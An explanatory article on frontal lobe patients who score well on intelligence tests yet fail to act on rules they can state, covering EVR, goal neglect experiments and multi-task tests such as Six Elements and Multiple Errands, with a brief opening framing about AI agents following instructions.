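# General competence and the checking of one's own subgoals in frontal lobe patients and AI agents

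## Frontal lobe damage and normal test scores

Some people with damage to the frontal lobes, the front part of the brain, do well on intelligence tests and can explain what a task requires, yet leave parts of it undone. Neurologists and psychologists have described such patients since the 1930s, usually one at a time, and still disagree about what they have lost. A similar question now comes up about AI agents, which are language models that act over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. The question is whether a system that solves hard problems and can repeat its instructions also carries out everything in them.

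One of the best-documented patients is an accountant whom Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described in 1985 under the initials EVR. When he was 35, doctors found a large meningioma, a tumour of the membranes around the brain, pressing on both frontal lobes. Surgery to remove it left him with damage to the underside and the lower inner surface of both lobes. *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man* (Loring and Meador, 2006) reports that he went back to work after three months, but quit to invest in a building partnership with a former co-worker and lost his entire savings. Several employers then fired him, mostly for lateness and disorganisation. His wife left him, and he moved in with his parents, remarried and divorced again. He spent some entire days shaving and washing his hair. He compared brands and prices at length before buying anything small, and he refused to throw away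 dead houseplants or any of his five broken television sets.

No one would expect this from his test results. Newstead, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox*, put his IQ at over 130. Loring and Meador report lower scores from two years after the surgery, 120 on the verbal part of the test and 108 on the non-verbal part. The scores probably come from different test sessions, but all are above the population average of 100. He also reasoned well about other people's problems. When an examiner described a psychiatrist who refused to treat a patient after learning that the patient had resorted to cannibalism to survive, EVR answered that the psychiatrist's duty was to treat and not to judge. Eslinger and Damasio thought that he still knew normal patterns of social behaviour and could recall them on request, but that "real life situations failed to evoke them".

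A subgoal is one of the requirements of a larger task. Arriving on time is a subgoal of keeping a job, and EVR could presumably have said so. Neuropsychologists call a pattern like his, with one ability impaired and another spared, a dissociation. A dissociation does not by itself show that the two abilities are separate. Running a life may be harder than taking a test, in which case a mild general loss would show up in daily life first. So researchers look for a double dissociation, in which other patients show the reverse pattern, because difficulty alone cannot easily explain both.

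### How lesion studies work

The frontal lobes lie behind the forehead. The textbook chapter *The Frontal Lobes* estimates that they take up as much as about half of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The rear part controls movement and contains an area for producing speech. In front of that is the prefrontal cortex, where EVR had his damage. The chapter also warns that people may have credited these areas with intelligence by default, because it was so hard to identify a clear set of functions for them.

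Much of what researchers know about the frontal lobes comes from lesion studies, which compare the test scores of people who have damage in a particular place with those of people who don't. D'Esposito (2023), in *A Tale About the Frontal Lobes as Told by a Neurologist*, values the method because damage shows what stops working, whereas recordings of brain activity give only indirect evidence of how one region depends on another. Roca, Parr and colleagues (2010), in *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions*, used a typical modern design. They recruited 44 patients, most of whom had had a stroke or surgery to remove a tumour, and traced each patient's damage on a brain scan. Their 33 healthy volunteers matched the patients in age and in estimated IQ before the injury. Few people have an IQ score from before a brain injury, so the researchers estimated it from tests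 of reading, a skill that tends to survive brain damage.

A study that compares frontal lobe patients only with healthy people could mistake a general effect of having a brain tumour for an effect of frontal damage. *Preoperative executive functioning impairments in patients with a meningioma* covers 353 people, tested before surgery, with the kind of tumour EVR had. On average they scored below the norms on almost every test, wherever in the brain the tumour was.

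Researchers usually describe what the frontal lobes do in terms of executive function, meaning the processes that organise and control other mental processes in pursuit of a goal. Examples include planning, switching between tasks and holding back an impulse. The term refers to a kind of mental work, not a place in the brain, although many writers use "frontal" and "executive" interchangeably.

The classic test of executive function is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. A person sorts cards that differ in the colour, shape and number of their symbols. The examiner says only "correct" or "incorrect", so the person must work out the sorting rule by trial and error. After ten correct cards in a row, the examiner changes the rule without warning. The test ends after six such runs or 128 cards.

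Brenda Milner, a psychologist in Montreal, gave this test to epilepsy patients before and after surgeons removed part of the cortex. Kolb (2022) reports in *Brenda Milner* that patients who lost tissue on the upper outer side of the frontal lobes completed an average of 3.3 rules before the operation and 1.4 after it. Scores hardly changed (5.3 before, 4.9 after) in a comparison group who lost tissue from the underside of the frontal lobes and from the temporal lobes. EVR's result fits with the comparison group's, since his damage was on the underside and inner surface of the frontal lobes and he completed all six rules in 70 cards, where the minimum is 60. So a normal card-sorting score doesn't prove that the frontal lobes are healthy. A poor score doesn't prove frontal damage either, because Roca and colleagues cite several studies that found card-sorting deficits in patients with damage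 elsewhere.

Milner's patients also showed a clean double dissociation. She asked them to write as many words as they could that began with a given letter, and separately tested their verbal memory. Patients with left frontal removals produced about 35 words, against about 58 for patients with left temporal removals. The frontal group did better on the memory test, scoring 18.9 against 12.4 for the temporal group. Both groups had a mean IQ of 115.3. Kolb tested one of the left frontal patients, a professor of botany with a superior verbal IQ, who wrote very few words, sat in silence for some minutes and then said he couldn't think of any more.

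### What an IQ score measures

All of these patients had good IQs, so it matters what goes into the number. The British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in the early 1900s that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look nothing alike. He proposed that a common factor, general intelligence or *g*, contributes to success on all of them. In its simplest form the idea is:

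score on a test = (loading × *g*) + whatever is peculiar to that test

The loading measures how strongly a test reflects *g*. If it is 0.8, *g* accounts for 0.8 squared, or 64%, of the differences between people on that test.

Nobody has observed *g* directly. Researchers infer it from correlations, which have other possible explanations. The main rival view, which Roca and colleagues trace to Godfrey Thomson, is that there is no single ingredient and a general test score reflects the combined activity of many separate processes. If Spearman was right, a patient who loses *g* through brain damage should get somewhat worse at nearly everything, whereas on Thomson's view a patient could lose one process, do badly at tasks that need it, and keep most other abilities.

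Psychologists also distinguish fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems, from crystallised intelligence, which is acquired knowledge and skill, such as vocabulary. The difference is most obvious in old age, when people reason more slowly but keep their vocabulary. Tests of fluid intelligence are the best single measures of *g*. Roca and colleagues describe crystallised intelligence as less dependent on the frontal lobes.

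Cattell's Culture Fair test measures little besides fluid intelligence. It has four timed sets of puzzles made of geometric figures. In one set the person continues a series, in another they pick the odd one out, and the other two use pattern grids and spatial relations. None of the puzzles requires general knowledge. The test's loading on the common factor, *g*, is 0.81, so *g* accounts for about two thirds of the variance in scores.

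The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS), the test clinicians have used most, works differently. It consists of varied subtests, including vocabulary, general knowledge, arithmetic and block puzzles, and the IQ is in effect their average. This average can hide a large loss on a few subtests. Suppose a patient scored 13 on each of eleven subtests before an injury, where the population mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 3. If the injury lowers the scores on the two subtests that depend most on solving new problems by six points each, a severe loss, the average falls from 13 to 11.9, which is still comfortably above the population mean. A clinician who saw only the total and had no earlier score to compare it with would find nothing wrong.

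### Why early researchers thought frontal damage spared intelligence

The belief that adults can lose much of their frontal lobes and keep their intelligence comes in large part from K.M., a patient Donald Hebb and Wilder Penfield described in 1940. He had fractured his skull at 16 and developed severe epilepsy. When he was 27, Penfield removed about a third of the mass of his frontal lobes. Two months later his IQ had risen from 83 to 94. Hebb concluded that the frontal lobes are important for developing intelligence in childhood but play only a minor role afterwards.

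K.M.'s case is weaker evidence than it looks. Loring and Meador point out that Hebb and Penfield used different versions of the IQ test before and after the operation, and that the second version had no vocabulary section and tended to produce higher scores. K.M. probably gained from practice on another test, where his score rose from 63 to 71. A bigger problem is that he had lived with damaged frontal lobes and seizures for eleven years when he scored 83, so the comparison shows that removing diseased tissue did him no further harm, but not how much the original injury had harmed him. His daily life also improved after the operation, which is nearly the opposite of what happened to EVR. Before the operation, K.M. would set out to post a letter and forget to do it, and afterwards he joined the army and managed his own money.

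Sidney Weinstein and Hans-Lukas Teuber had better data in 1957. They studied veterans with penetrating head wounds and could use scores from army tests the men had taken before they were injured. They too found no lasting drop in men with frontal wounds. But the army's test relied heavily on what the men already knew, so a man could lose a fair amount of fluid intelligence without losing many points. Corkin, Rosen and colleagues (1989) followed veterans of the Second World War from the 1950s to the 1980s. In *Penetrating head injury in young adulthood exacerbates cognitive decline in later years*, they describe the test as "largely verbal", with sections on vocabulary, arithmetic and counting blocks.

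A normal IQ score is not enough to establish that a frontal lobe patient's intelligence is intact. In *Fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions*, Duncan, Burgess and Emslie (1995) found frontal lobe patients with superior WAIS scores who did far worse on tests of fluid intelligence. However, *A Meta-Analysis of Relationships between Measures of Wisconsin Card Sorting and Intelligence* treats the matter as controversial, partly because Daniel Tranel's group found no link between frontal damage and low scores on Matrix Reasoning, a set of new visual problems in the WAIS's third edition.

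### The frontal lobe paradox

Clinicians speak of the frontal lobe paradox, or the knowing-doing dissociation, when someone with frontal damage, like EVR, does well in interviews and tests and can describe a sensible course of action, but then fails to carry it out. D'Esposito retells an example from the neurologist Frank Benson. A hospital patient had diabetes insipidus, a disorder of water balance, and staff had to limit how much he drank. They told him not to drink any water and not to go near the water fountain. Within minutes he was drinking from it, and when someone asked what he had just been told, he repeated the instruction correctly. The example is imperfect because the disease itself causes intense thirst, so a person with healthy frontal lobes might have struggled as well.

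A common explanation is that an office test has clear rules and an examiner who says when to start, while everyday life has neither. Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2022) note in *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions* that more lifelike tasks, the best known being the Multiple Errands Test, detect problems that the classic executive tests miss.

Newstead and colleagues set out to map everything written about the paradox. They screened 20,537 search results and found 28 relevant texts, including news articles and a briefing for members of the UK parliament. Seven were case studies, six of them from before 2000, and none of the seven used the term. Only three were empirical studies. Apart from the books that coined the two phrases, only two academic texts used either one, and both were position articles, which argue for a view without presenting new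 data. Position articles tended to cite earlier position articles, sometimes by the same people.

One person did most of the screening for the review, and, as is normal for a scoping review, nobody graded the quality of the studies. The search used six set phrases, so it missed relevant work that used other terms. Neither Duncan's 1995 paper nor the study by Roca and colleagues is among the 28 studies, although both bear directly on why a frontal lobe patient might pass one test and fail another. The pattern appears to be real in a number of carefully described people, but nobody knows how common it is.

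This matters in practice because professionals often have to decide from a conversation whether someone can manage alone. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which governs such decisions in England and Wales, an assessor must judge whether a person can understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate a decision. The man at the water fountain could do all of this except use what he knew, which is the ability an interview is worst at testing. Newstead and colleagues describe how good language and verbal reasoning can mask a patient's difficulties, and how patients may underestimate the support they need. An assessor may then judge them far more self-sufficient than they are and leave them without care or protection. EVR was misjudged in a similar way when one evaluation attributed his troubles to emotional and psychological adjustment, ruled out any neurological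 cause and suggested psychotherapy.

In *Fifty Years of Prefrontal Cortex Research*, Burgess and Stuss (2017) write that clinicians are "still desperately in need of new ways of measuring executive function". Newstead and colleagues agree that current assessments fall short, but worry that lawmakers will rewrite the rules based on a few old case reports and a circle of opinion pieces, before anyone has done the research.

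## Goal neglect: stating a rule without acting on it

The patient at the water fountain could repeat the instruction he was breaking. The Soviet neuropsychologist Alexander Luria had described the same mismatch in 1966. When he asked patients to raise a hand when a light came on, a patient might see the light and say "I must raise my hand!" but make no attempt to raise it. Twenty years later the British memory researcher Alan Baddeley wrote about a man who had scissors and string and was told not to cut yet, but began cutting at once. When someone pointed out the mistake, he said "Yes, I know I'm not to cut it" and carried on cutting.

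Baddeley, Duncan and Emslie retell both stories in *The central executive component of working memory* and explain that the mismatch is hard to study because it occurs only occasionally and unpredictably. So they designed a task that produces it often. The report, written for the US Air Force in the early 1990s, covers the first experiments. Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996) named the phenomenon goal neglect in *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*.

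A person shows goal neglect when they disregard a task requirement that they understood and still remember. Several more ordinary failures look the same to an observer. The person may have misunderstood the rule, forgotten it, been unable to follow it (perhaps because everything happened too fast), or decided not to bother. An experimenter must rule these out before calling an error goal neglect. Duncan and his co-authors write that to the person it is as though the requirement "slips the subject's mind".

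The man with the scissors doesn't fit that description well, since a reminder made no difference to him. Perhaps he couldn't resist using scissors that were in his hand, which is a different problem from losing track of a rule. Luria's patients, who did nothing, are closer to what the experiments later studied.

### The letter-monitoring task

A trial takes under seven seconds. The words WATCH LEFT or WATCH RIGHT appear on a screen for one second. Thirteen pairs of characters then flash up in the centre, one pair after another, each for a fifth of a second with a gap of the same length. Some pairs are letters and some are digits. There are three rules:

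1. Say the letters aloud and ignore the digits.
2. Say only the letters on the side named at the start.
3. After the tenth pair, a plus or a minus sign appears in the middle of the screen. From then on, plus means watch the right side and minus means watch the left.

One sample trial opens with WATCH RIGHT. Five of the first ten pairs are digits, and the other five are the letter pairs X E, B C, H A, L Q and T M. The person should therefore say "E, C, A, Q, M". The sign then appears, followed by one more pair of digits and the letter pairs N F and R Y. The correct answer is "N, R" after a minus and "F, Y" after a plus. A person who ignores the sign says "F, Y" either way.

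On half the trials, the sign pointed to the side the person was already watching, so someone who ignored it still got those trials right. Baddeley and colleagues therefore scored people on sets of four trials, two of which required switching sides. To pass a set, a person had to get at least one switch trial and at least one stay trial right. Each person did three blocks of three sets.

The first large group consisted of 90 healthy adults aged 29 to 47, recruited through an employment agency. In the first block, 73 of them passed two or three sets and another two passed one. The remaining 15 passed none, and their answers showed that they were all ignoring the sign altogether. Fourteen of them stayed on whichever side the trial had started with.

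### Ruling out the ordinary explanations

Before the test began, the experimenters checked that each person understood the rule. After a practice trial, they asked what to do on seeing a plus and on seeing a minus. If the person answered wrongly, they repeated the rule and gave more practice until the answer was right.

They also made the rule hard to forget. Throughout the test, a piece of paper reading MINUS lay on the table to the person's left and one reading PLUS lay to the right. At the end of the first block, the experimenter asked for the rule again, and everyone stated it correctly, including the 15 who had never followed it.

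These people might still have been too slow to change sides in the time available, and the second block tested this. Everyone had just repeated the rule, and after every trial the experimenter asked half of the group which sign had appeared, which side they had watched, and whether they had got it right. Seven of the 15 began to follow the sign and did the rest of the task correctly. The pairs came as fast as before and the rule was the same, so at least these seven had not been too slow.

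Baddeley and colleagues did not test separately for refusal, but refusal explains the results poorly. In pilot tests people always followed the first two rules, so they were evidently trying, and it would be odd to refuse the third rule and then adopt it because someone asked about it. It is harder to dismiss the possibility that some people found the third rule a nuisance and dropped it until the experimenter took an interest.

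The order in which people caught on gives further evidence. Baddeley and colleagues used a hazard function, a tool from survival statistics that gives the chance of an event at each step among those to whom it hasn't happened yet. Here the event is passing a set for the first time:

hazard at a set = people who pass for the first time ÷ people who have not passed before

The table gives the hazard for three of their experiments. They published it mostly as proportions, which we can multiply by the group sizes to get head counts.

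| Set | 90 adults aged 29–47 | 41 adults aged 60–70 | 38 adults aged 40–50, with a second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1, first | 60 of 90 (.67) | 15 of 41 (.37) | 14 of 38 (.37) |
| Block 1, second | 14 of 30 (.47) | 6 of 26 (.23) | 12 of 24 (.50) |
| Block 1, third | 1 of 16 (.06) | 3 of 20 (.15) | 4 of 12 (.33) |
| Block 2, first | 6 of 15 (.40) | 5 of 17 (.29) | 3 of 8 (.38) |
| Block 2, second | 1 of 9 (.11) | 1 of 12 (.08) | 3 of 5 (.60) |
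| Block 2, third | 0 of 8 | 0 of 11 | 2 of 2 (1.00) |
| Block 3, first | 0 of 8 | 5 of 11 (.45) | |
| Block 3, second | 1 of 8 (.13) | 3 of 6 (.50) | |
| Block 3, third | 1 of 7 (.14) | 3 of 3 (1.00) | |

In the group of 90, two thirds passed the first set. Nearly half of the rest passed the second, but only one of the remaining 16 passed the third. The hazard, which is the proportion of people still failing who pass the next set, had fallen to .06, but it jumped to .40 at the start of the second block. The fall alone doesn't mean much, because the quickest people pass first and leave the slower ones behind. But that sorting can't explain the jump, which occurred among people who had just failed three times. The difference at that point was that the experimenter had drawn attention to the rule.

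People also rarely failed a set after passing one, so the difficulty seems to be in getting the rule to take effect initially.

Six of the 90 never passed a set, and that group's results alone can't show that they were able to. The older group provides evidence that people who keep failing can pass. In its second block, half the people got the same questions as before, and the other half saw large, unexplained arrows around the sign. Neither helped much, and 11 people were still failing at the end of the block. In the third block, the experimenter told people outright when they had misused the sign and asked them to correct the mistake, and all 11 passed by the end of the block. In the group with a second task, explicit correction began in the second block, and all eight people who had failed the first block passed during the second.

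### Who neglects the sign

All 90 people in the first group also took Cattell's Culture Fair test, which measures fluid intelligence with geometric puzzles. Almost everyone who scored more than one standard deviation below the population mean showed neglect, and no one who scored more than one standard deviation above it did. Yet the correlation between failing the first block and errors on the Culture Fair was only .38, partly because few people had extreme scores and only 15 failed. A correlation between a yes-or-no outcome and a continuous score stays low when one of the two outcomes is rare.

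The older group had more low scorers, with a mean of 91 on the Culture Fair, and the correlation between Culture Fair scores and neglect rose to .54. Baddeley and colleagues also used this group to check whether language was the problem, since people who neglect the sign are failing to use a spoken instruction. The group's mean on a vocabulary test was 107, and vocabulary had almost no relation to neglect, with a correlation of .05, so neglect clearly did not depend on how much people had learned over their lives. Neglect correlated .23 with a test of memory for words in sentences and .39 with a reading comprehension test. The gap between .54 and .39 is too small to mean much in a sample of 41, so reading comprehension may well matter.

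Geometric puzzles predict whether someone obeys a plus sign, perhaps because the two tasks make similar demands. Baddeley and colleagues point out that in a typical puzzle the right answer has to match a pattern in several respects at once, such as shape, elongation and shading, and nobody tells the person which ones count. They have to find each requirement in the material and keep to all of them while choosing. Every puzzle is also new, so practice on the last one is of limited use. The third rule of the letter task is likewise added to two others in an unfamiliar task, and nothing enforces it.

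In the group of 38, Baddeley and colleagues raised the number of requirements by adding a second task. On every trial a dot appeared briefly above or below the stream of characters, and the person had to press one of two keys to show where it was. Participants heard all the instructions for both tasks before any practice. Half heard about the letters first and half about the dots first.

Neglect of the sign correlated .56 with Culture Fair errors in this group, and the order of the instructions made no difference to it. Order did affect neglect of the dots. People who heard about the dots first missed an average of 3.17 in the first block of 12 trials, and their misses were only weakly related to fluid intelligence (a correlation of .12). People who heard about the dots last missed 6.61, and the correlation was .64. Everyone could still describe the dot rule at the end of the block, and everyone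 began responding to the dots when the experimenter pointed out the omissions. Baddeley and colleagues suggest that order affected only the dots because the dot task takes just a few sentences to explain, so putting it first hardly changes the position of the sign rule, which comes late in a long explanation. Each half of the group had only about 19 people, and the researchers wanted the experiment repeated before relying on the result.

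The 1996 paper lists three conditions that bring on goal neglect: a new task, several requirements at once, and weak feedback about errors. Duncan and colleagues report that neglect is closely related to *g* under these conditions.

### Duncan's model of the task

John Duncan's explanation starts from the need to select one goal from the many a person could pursue at any moment. Some candidate goals come from the surroundings. For example, someone who walks into the kitchen to make breakfast and finds that the cat has let a live bird loose will probably put off breakfast. Other candidates are steps towards goals the person already has. In Baddeley and colleagues' version, each candidate is weighted by importance, and the one with the most weight controls what the person does next. A spoken instruction adds another candidate, which usually has enough weight to win, especially in a laboratory,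 where people expect to do as the experimenter asks. In goal neglect, the instruction doesn't have enough weight, although the person could recite it at any time.

In 2008 Duncan's group developed this into the idea of a task model. Bhandari and Duncan (2014), in *Goal neglect and knowledge chunking in the construction of novel behaviour*, describe it as a structure that people build from the facts and rules in their instructions as they hear them. Its capacity is limited, so the parts compete for it as the model fills up, and a part left weakly represented may not affect behaviour.

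If a crowded task model causes goal neglect, then neglect should depend on how much the person was told at the outset, even if most of it never comes up. Ordinary overload, by contrast, comes from having too much to do at one moment, so making that moment easier should help.

One of the 2008 experiments tested this with pairs of digits surrounded by coloured shapes. If the two shapes matched in either colour or form, but not both, the person pressed a key on the side of the larger digit. Otherwise the person did nothing. One group learned only these rules. A second group also learned to add the digits together if there were no shapes, but the experimenters then told them that such trials would not come up, and none did. Both groups therefore did the same task, but the people who had learned the extra rule were much more likely to neglect one of the others, typically by pressing a key when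 the shapes matched in both colour and form. Most could still state the rule they were breaking.

The brain-imaging study *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control* found a similar result. Participants missed more targets when they had four rules to keep ready than when they had two, even though only one rule applied at any time.

### Testing the model

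Psychologists already had the concept of working memory, the limited ability to hold information in mind while using it. If the task model were only another name for working memory, the usual tests of working memory should predict fluid intelligence just as well. Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* with 88 people aged 19 to 65. Each person learned two sets of five rules for responding to pictures of animals or shapes, and had to answer questions about every rule correctly before starting.

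The share of correct responses correlated .57 with the Culture Fair score. The correlations for the standard tests were lower: .38 for repeating lists of digits, .45 for repeating a sequence of positions, .36 for remembering coloured dots and .35 for remembering words while checking sums. The difference from .57 was statistically significant for all except the sequence of positions, where it may be due to chance. So following new rules seems to draw on something that the standard tests measure less well.

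In this study, people got fewer than a quarter of the trials right for 28% of the rules, which was the researchers' threshold for neglect. In 65% of those cases the person could still state the rule afterwards, so about 18% of all rules meet the strict definition of goal neglect. The other failures may have been forgetting. The correlation with the Culture Fair stayed at .57 when the researchers left out the forgotten rules. But each picture was on the screen for only two seconds, and the average person got 56% of responses right. Nobody showed that people were able to follow the rules they broke, whereas the experimenters had shown this for the older adults in the letter task.

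Bhandari and Duncan removed the time pressure by giving their 32 participants, aged 40 to 67, up to 20 seconds for each response. Each task had two sub-tasks that came up in random order. In one sub-task, for example, the screen showed a motorbike above two boxes, and the person had to touch the box with a lower-case letter in it. On a quarter of the trials, there was a dot below that box, and they had to touch the dot instead. People were likely to neglect this rule. In the complex version, there were four pictures, and the person first had to use a plus or minus sign to choose a side and then pick the motorbike over a car. The other sub-task worked the same way with different material, such as books, and could also be simple or complex.

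Extra rules made people more likely to ignore the dot only when those rules belonged to the same sub-task, so the total number of rules doesn't explain the errors. Extra rules about the books, for example, had no measurable effect on how people handled the motorbikes. The difficulty of the individual trial didn't explain the errors either. Among people who had learned the complex version, accuracy on trials with a dot was 84% when the trial showed a single picture and 81% when it was a full trial, a difference that could easily be chance.

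Bhandari and Duncan concluded that people divide a task into chunks and that neglect depends on how much each chunk contains. In a second experiment, with 48 people, they tried to break up the chunks by alternating between the rules of the two sub-tasks as they explained them. This made no difference, so people seem to divide a task according to its structure rather than how it is explained. They also found that neglect sets in over the first few trials, as people try to turn the instructions into actions. On the 2008 account, a person could lose a rule while still listening to the instructions.

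The errors in these self-paced tasks were more mixed than in the letter task. In 78 cases across the two experiments, someone got half or fewer of the special trials right. The person simply ignored the dot or its equivalent in only 17 of these cases. More often they confused two symbols or used a rule from another sub-task, and in 32 of the 78 cases what they said afterwards showed they had the rule wrong. Researchers now use "goal neglect" for a wider range of failures than Baddeley and colleagues first did, and some findings about the wider range may not apply to the narrower one.

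The most serious challenge to the model comes from another group's paper, *Goal neglect, fluid intelligence and processing speed* (2017). Iveson, Della Sala and colleagues used the letter-monitoring task again, giving some people three rules and others four or five. In most cases the extra rules concerned things that never appeared, such as letters printed in red. Across three experiments with 243 people, the extra rules did not change how often people neglected the sign.

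Fluid intelligence also mattered less than Duncan's group had found. After the researchers controlled for processing speed, the correlation between IQ and neglect was only −.18 among adults under 36 and −.10, indistinguishable from zero, among those over 60. In the older adults, slow reactions predicted neglect better than IQ did. Iveson and colleagues propose that slow people may take so long to apply the new rule that the last letters have gone before they are ready. When the researchers shortened the gaps between pairs from 200 to 160 milliseconds, older adults neglected the sign more often, although the people who did the faster version were also several years older on average.

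Speed can't be the whole explanation, because Bhandari and Duncan's participants had 20 seconds and some still ignored a rule. It also wouldn't explain why people in the original experiments improved when the experimenter asked them about the rule. And the young adults in the 2017 study had a mean IQ of 120, so the sample included few of the low scorers who showed most of the neglect in earlier work. Still, the finding about the number of rules is hard to reconcile with the rest. An extra task made neglect more likely in 2008, but a more complex second sub-task did not in 2014, and neither did one or two extra rules within the same task in 2017. Iveson and colleagues suggest that rules may compete only when they resemble each other. If they are right, the length of a list of instructions poorly predicts whether someone will neglect part of it.

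Goal neglect is linked to inattention as well as to fluid intelligence. Elisa, Balaguer-Ballester and Parris (2016), in *Inattention, Working Memory, and Goal Neglect in a Community Sample*, found that adults under 36 who reported more everyday inattention, such as trouble concentrating, did worse on a measure of goal neglect. The study did not select participants for a diagnosis of attention deficit disorder.

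### Frontal patients and healthy people

Baddeley and colleagues also gave the letter task to seven people with head injuries whose brain scans showed damage largely confined to the frontal lobes. Five of the seven ignored the sign throughout the first block, compared with 15 of the 90 healthy adults. The 1996 paper describes neglect as extremely common after frontal damage.

Brain stimulation is another way to test whether the frontal lobes are involved. Arabacı, Cakir and Parris (2024), in *The effect of high-frequency rTMS over left DLPFC and fluid abilities*, applied magnetic pulses to the upper outer part of the left frontal lobe in 26 healthy young adults for 20 minutes, at a frequency that tends to make the tissue beneath the coil more active. On another day the same people had a sham session, with the coil turned on its edge so it did not stimulate the brain. They did the letter task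 after each session.

Arabacı and her co-authors conclude that stimulation reduced goal neglect, mainly in people with high fluid ability. The raw scores give little support for this. On trials that required switching sides, the average was .88 after real stimulation and .87 after the sham. A benefit appears only when the analysis adjusts for age and reasoning test scores, and it is larger for people with higher reasoning scores. A sample of 26 people is small for this kind of analysis. The participants also showed very little neglect that stimulation could reduce. People who ignore the sign do worse on switch trials than on stay trials, but this group did slightly better on switch trials in both sessions. The study is at most weak evidence that this part of the frontal lobe is involved.

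The patients remain the better evidence, but it is unclear what we can conclude from their neglect. Fifteen healthy adults also recited a rule and broke it, and they tended to have low scores on a test of fluid intelligence. The seven patients had low scores too, averaging 89 on the Culture Fair, about 11 points below healthy people of similar age, background and reading ability. So although a patient who recites a rule and breaks it seems to have kept their competence and lost control over their behaviour, the patients may have neglected the sign for the same reason as other people with similar scores.

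The healthy adults in their sixties averaged 91, close enough to the patients' scores for a rough comparison. Seventeen of these 41 people (41%) failed the first block, compared with 71% of the patients and 17% of the younger adults. With only seven patients, the difference between the patients and the older adults could be due to chance. One patient scored 97, slightly above the matched healthy people, and still ignored the sign, but some healthy people with scores near the average ignored it too.

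Goal neglect shows that someone can know a rule without following it. This can happen because they are not very good at organising a new task, which is also much of what a fluid intelligence test measures, so goal neglect alone doesn't separate competence from control. To show that frontal damage impairs something beyond fluid intelligence, researchers have to compare patients with healthy people who have the same fluid intelligence, or find tasks on which patients fail even though their fluid intelligence is high.

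## Tests of several open tasks at once: Six Elements, Multiple Errands and Hotel

In the letter-monitoring task, a plus or minus sign signals when to change what one is doing, but in everyday life there is often no such signal. Someone cooking a meal, for example, has to leave the sauce and turn to the rice at some point without a cue.

Two British neuropsychologists, Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess, introduced the Six Elements Test and the Multiple Errands Test in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (1991). In *Developing and Validating a Big-Store Multiple Errands Test*, Antoniak, Clores and colleagues (2019) trace the idea to a complaint that standard tests rarely leave patients to organise their own behaviour for more than a few minutes or to manage tasks that compete for time. In both new tests, a person has 15 to 30 minutes to divide among several simple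 tasks under a few rules. They do one task at a time and decide when to leave it, while the examiner keeps out of the way.

### What the tests ask people to do

The original Six Elements Test gives a person 15 minutes for two sets of three tasks, and asks them to score as highly as they can while keeping to five rules. Clinicians now use a shorter version, the Modified Six Elements Test, which Suchy, Gereau Mora and colleagues (2024), in *Six elements test vs D-KEFS*, describe in detail. It lasts ten minutes. The person dictates answers to two story prompts, works through two sets of simple sums and names the objects in two sets of pictures. The examiner explains that nobody can finish all six tasks in the time. The person should do at least part of each one, and should avoid doing two tasks of the same kind in a row. The scoring ignores how many sums they get right:

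score = tasks attempted − rule breaks − 1 if any single task took more than 271 seconds

Suppose someone dictates an answer to the first story prompt for five minutes, goes straight to the second prompt, and then does one set of sums and one set of pictures. They have attempted four tasks, broken one rule and spent too long on one task, so they score 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 out of 6, even if every answer was perfect.

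The Multiple Errands Test takes place among real shops. Shallice and Burgess ran it on a shopping street near the National Hospital in London. People had to buy things such as a brown loaf, find out facts such as the coldest place in Britain the day before, and be at a certain place at a certain time, all while spending as little money as possible. An observer followed them and recorded four kinds of error:

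- inefficiencies, where a better strategy was available
- rule breaks
- interpretation failures, where the person misunderstood what a task required
- task failures, where the person did not do a task or did not complete it properly

Only some of these errors resemble goal neglect. A person who misunderstands an errand has not disregarded a requirement they knew about, and someone who takes an inefficient route through the shops may still meet every requirement.

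### The three patients

All three of Shallice and Burgess's patients had suffered head injuries that damaged the prefrontal cortex. They did well on tests of perception, language and intelligence. In *Complex functions of human lateral frontopolar cortex*, Chau, Law and colleagues (2025) report that each patient scored above 112 on both the verbal and non-verbal parts of the Wechsler intelligence scale. Two of the three also did well on a range of standard frontal lobe tests.

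Yet all three had severe difficulty with both of the new tests. They typically spent too long on one task, which left too little time for the others. On the errands, they broke more rules and worked less efficiently than the nine healthy people Shallice and Burgess compared them with.

Shallice and Burgess concluded that neither poor memory nor poor motivation could explain these results. Poor memory is an unlikely explanation, at least in the versions of the errands test that Antoniak and others describe, because people carry a written list of the tasks and rules. Poor motivation is also an unlikely explanation when someone stays too long at a task, since a person who didn't care would be more likely to stop early.

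The strongest evidence for a separate deficit comes from the two patients who passed the standard frontal tests, but two people provide limited support for a general claim. Their IQ scores also don't rule out a loss of fluid intelligence, because a person can lose some and still have a high average on the Wechsler scale.

In *Strategy application disorder*, a review published nine years later, Burgess (2000) gave the pattern that name. He applied it to people who are disorganised and absent-minded in everyday life, and who plan and decide poorly, although they score normally on traditional tests. He acknowledged that good cases were rare in the literature, but pointed to group studies in which people's results on multi-task tests did not match their results on card sorting and word production tests. If that is right, executive function cannot be a single ability that one test could measure.

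### Why someone might fail to switch

Shallice and Burgess proposed that the patients formed suitable intentions but could not reactivate them after a delay unless something in front of them gave a direct reminder. Psychologists call the ability to carry out such delayed intentions prospective memory.

The proposal builds on a two-part model of action that Shallice had developed with the psychologist Donald Norman. The first part, contention scheduling, handles routine behaviour. Familiar actions compete, the situation favours one of them, and that action runs quickly and automatically. The second part, the supervisory attentional system, handles situations where routine isn't enough. It is slower and more flexible, and it lets people make a plan and monitor their progress.

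In the Six Elements Test, a page of sums prompts the person to do another sum, but nothing on it prompts them to switch to the picture task. They have to remember without a cue that, when they heard the instructions, they intended to do some of every task. In the model, this depends on the supervisory system. A patient with a weak supervisory system would do each sum correctly but keep doing sums instead of switching to the other tasks.

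Duncan's account of goal neglect also involves competition between possible actions, but he thinks people lose a requirement while they are building a model of the task, and that the amount they have to learn matters. Shallice and Burgess's patients would have built the model properly and lost track of part of it some minutes later. It is hard to tell the two accounts apart from a final score, because a person who never visits the pictures gets the same result either way.

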